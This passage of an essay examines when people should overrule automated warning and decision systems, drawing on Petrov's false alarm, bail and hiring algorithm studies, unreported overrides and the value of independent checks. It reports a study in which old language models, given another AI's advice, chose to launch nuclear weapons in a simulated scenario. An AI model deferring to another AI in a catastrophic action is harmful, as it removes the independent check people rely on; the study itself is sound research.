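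A third group had seen the AI make one obvious mistake earlier, and only 9.1% of them launched. This fits Petrov's story, since he knew his satellites had been rushed into service. The groups were small, so the percentages represent about 11 people in the first group and three or four in each of the others. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and Tao didn't test whether they would have trusted a human adviser as much.

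Tao also gave the scenarios to two old language models, ten times for each condition. In the last scenario, neither launched without the AI's advice, but with it GPT-4 launched four times in ten and GPT-3.5 nine times. Current models may do better, but a second AI won't necessarily be sceptical of the first.

### Judges, managers and bad exceptions

Courts and companies provide much larger samples of people disagreeing with algorithms, though in less dramatic settings. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York City judges deciding which defendants to release before trial, and trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to return to court.

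Testing the algorithm was difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers therefore used differences in leniency between judges who saw similar defendants. They started with the people lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would, then compared its choices with the stricter judge's. They estimated that the algorithm could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

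Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that predicted the judges' own decisions, and found that following its predictions would have worked better than following the judges. The part of a judge's decision that the model couldn't predict, which may have come from the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance, was mostly error, so the judges would have done better if they had been more predictable. Lewis Goldberg found the same with clinicians in 1970.

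Those judges had never seen the researchers' algorithm, so they weren't overruling it. In a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, bail judges did overrule an algorithm, and their decisions were usually worse than its recommendations. The weaker judges seemed to overreact to striking events, while the few who beat the algorithm made more use of relevant information that it lacked.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a similar pattern among hiring managers. They followed 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the change. Managers could still choose a low scorer over a high scorer, but those who did so more often, when hiring from similar groups of applicants, ended up with employees who left sooner.

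These results are strong evidence against a general policy of trusting people's instincts over a good algorithm, but weaker evidence about how to treat a nuclear alarm. Bail and hiring algorithms learn from thousands of past cases with known outcomes, while a missile-warning system has no past nuclear attacks to learn from. Petrov was judging a new machine in a situation that its designers hadn't tested properly, and an override is more likely to be right in those conditions.

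### Overrides that nobody hears about

Famous cases give a misleading impression of how often overrides succeed. Suppose officers overrule a warning system 1,000 times and are right 100 times. If newspapers report 20 of the successes and five of the 900 mistakes, readers will hear about four good overrides for every bad one, even though the officers were wrong nine times in ten.

Most needless overrides go unnoticed. A manager who rejects a good applicant against a machine's advice never finds out how well that person would have done. An officer who ignores a sound recommendation may not realise that doing so wasted a little time or fuel. Successful overrides are easier to notice, especially when they prevent a nuclear war.

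Secrecy distorts the record further. Petrov kept quiet for ten years, and the submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40. Before June 1980 NORAD didn't record cases in which its equipment sent out false data, although its staff thought this happened two or three times a year. Governments also have reasons to hide cases in which people wrongly trusted a machine, so some of the missing cases would count against the machines.

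Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences to evaluate possible missile detections between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. None turned out to be an attack. Officers had plenty of practice at dismissing warnings, with quick feedback, but no practice at recognising a real one. Someone who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have been right every time so far. Petrov had better reasons for disbelieving his alarm, but we can't tell that from the outcome alone.

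### What a second opinion is worth

The strongest lesson from these cases is the value of independent checks. Suppose a satellite system and a radar network each give a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same night only once in a million nights, on average. If the radar operators just repeat what the satellite display shows, the rate is still one in 1,000.

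Such checks miss more real attacks. If each system detects 99% of them, a rule that requires both to agree will catch only about 98%. That loss seems small compared with a nuclear war started because a system mistook sunlight on a cloud for an attack.

A person can supply the independent check, as Petrov did with his knowledge of the software. But people aren't always independent. Carlson deferred to a better radar, and everyone who received the report on the Chinese ship relied on one analyst's chatbot. The check also doesn't have to be human. Sensors ended Brzezinski's false alarm, and a person only had to pass on the message. As machines improve, people will remain useful as a check where they have information the machine lacks or make different mistakes. They could gradually lose that value if they get all their information from the machine they are supposed to check.

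None of these cases shows that people can outwit an adversary. No opponent was trying to predict what Petrov, Arkhipov or the officers at SAC would do, and the machines that misled people did so because they had broken down, misinterpreted natural phenomena or used bad data, not because anyone had designed them to deceive.

An intelligent enemy might exploit the same good reasoning. Petrov expected a real attack to involve a great many missiles. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers thought this way could have opened with five, aimed at the command bunkers. Officers at the American command posts also dismissed the warnings of June 1980 partly because the numbers made no sense. Hart and Goldwater asked whether those officers could have dealt with a real attack if an enemy had first fed nonsense into the system.

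One defence, which both people and computers could use, would be to choose at random which extra sensor to consult before dismissing a strange alarm, much as the Los Angeles airport police randomised their checkpoints. The enemy would then have to fool every sensor to be sure of fooling the one chosen.
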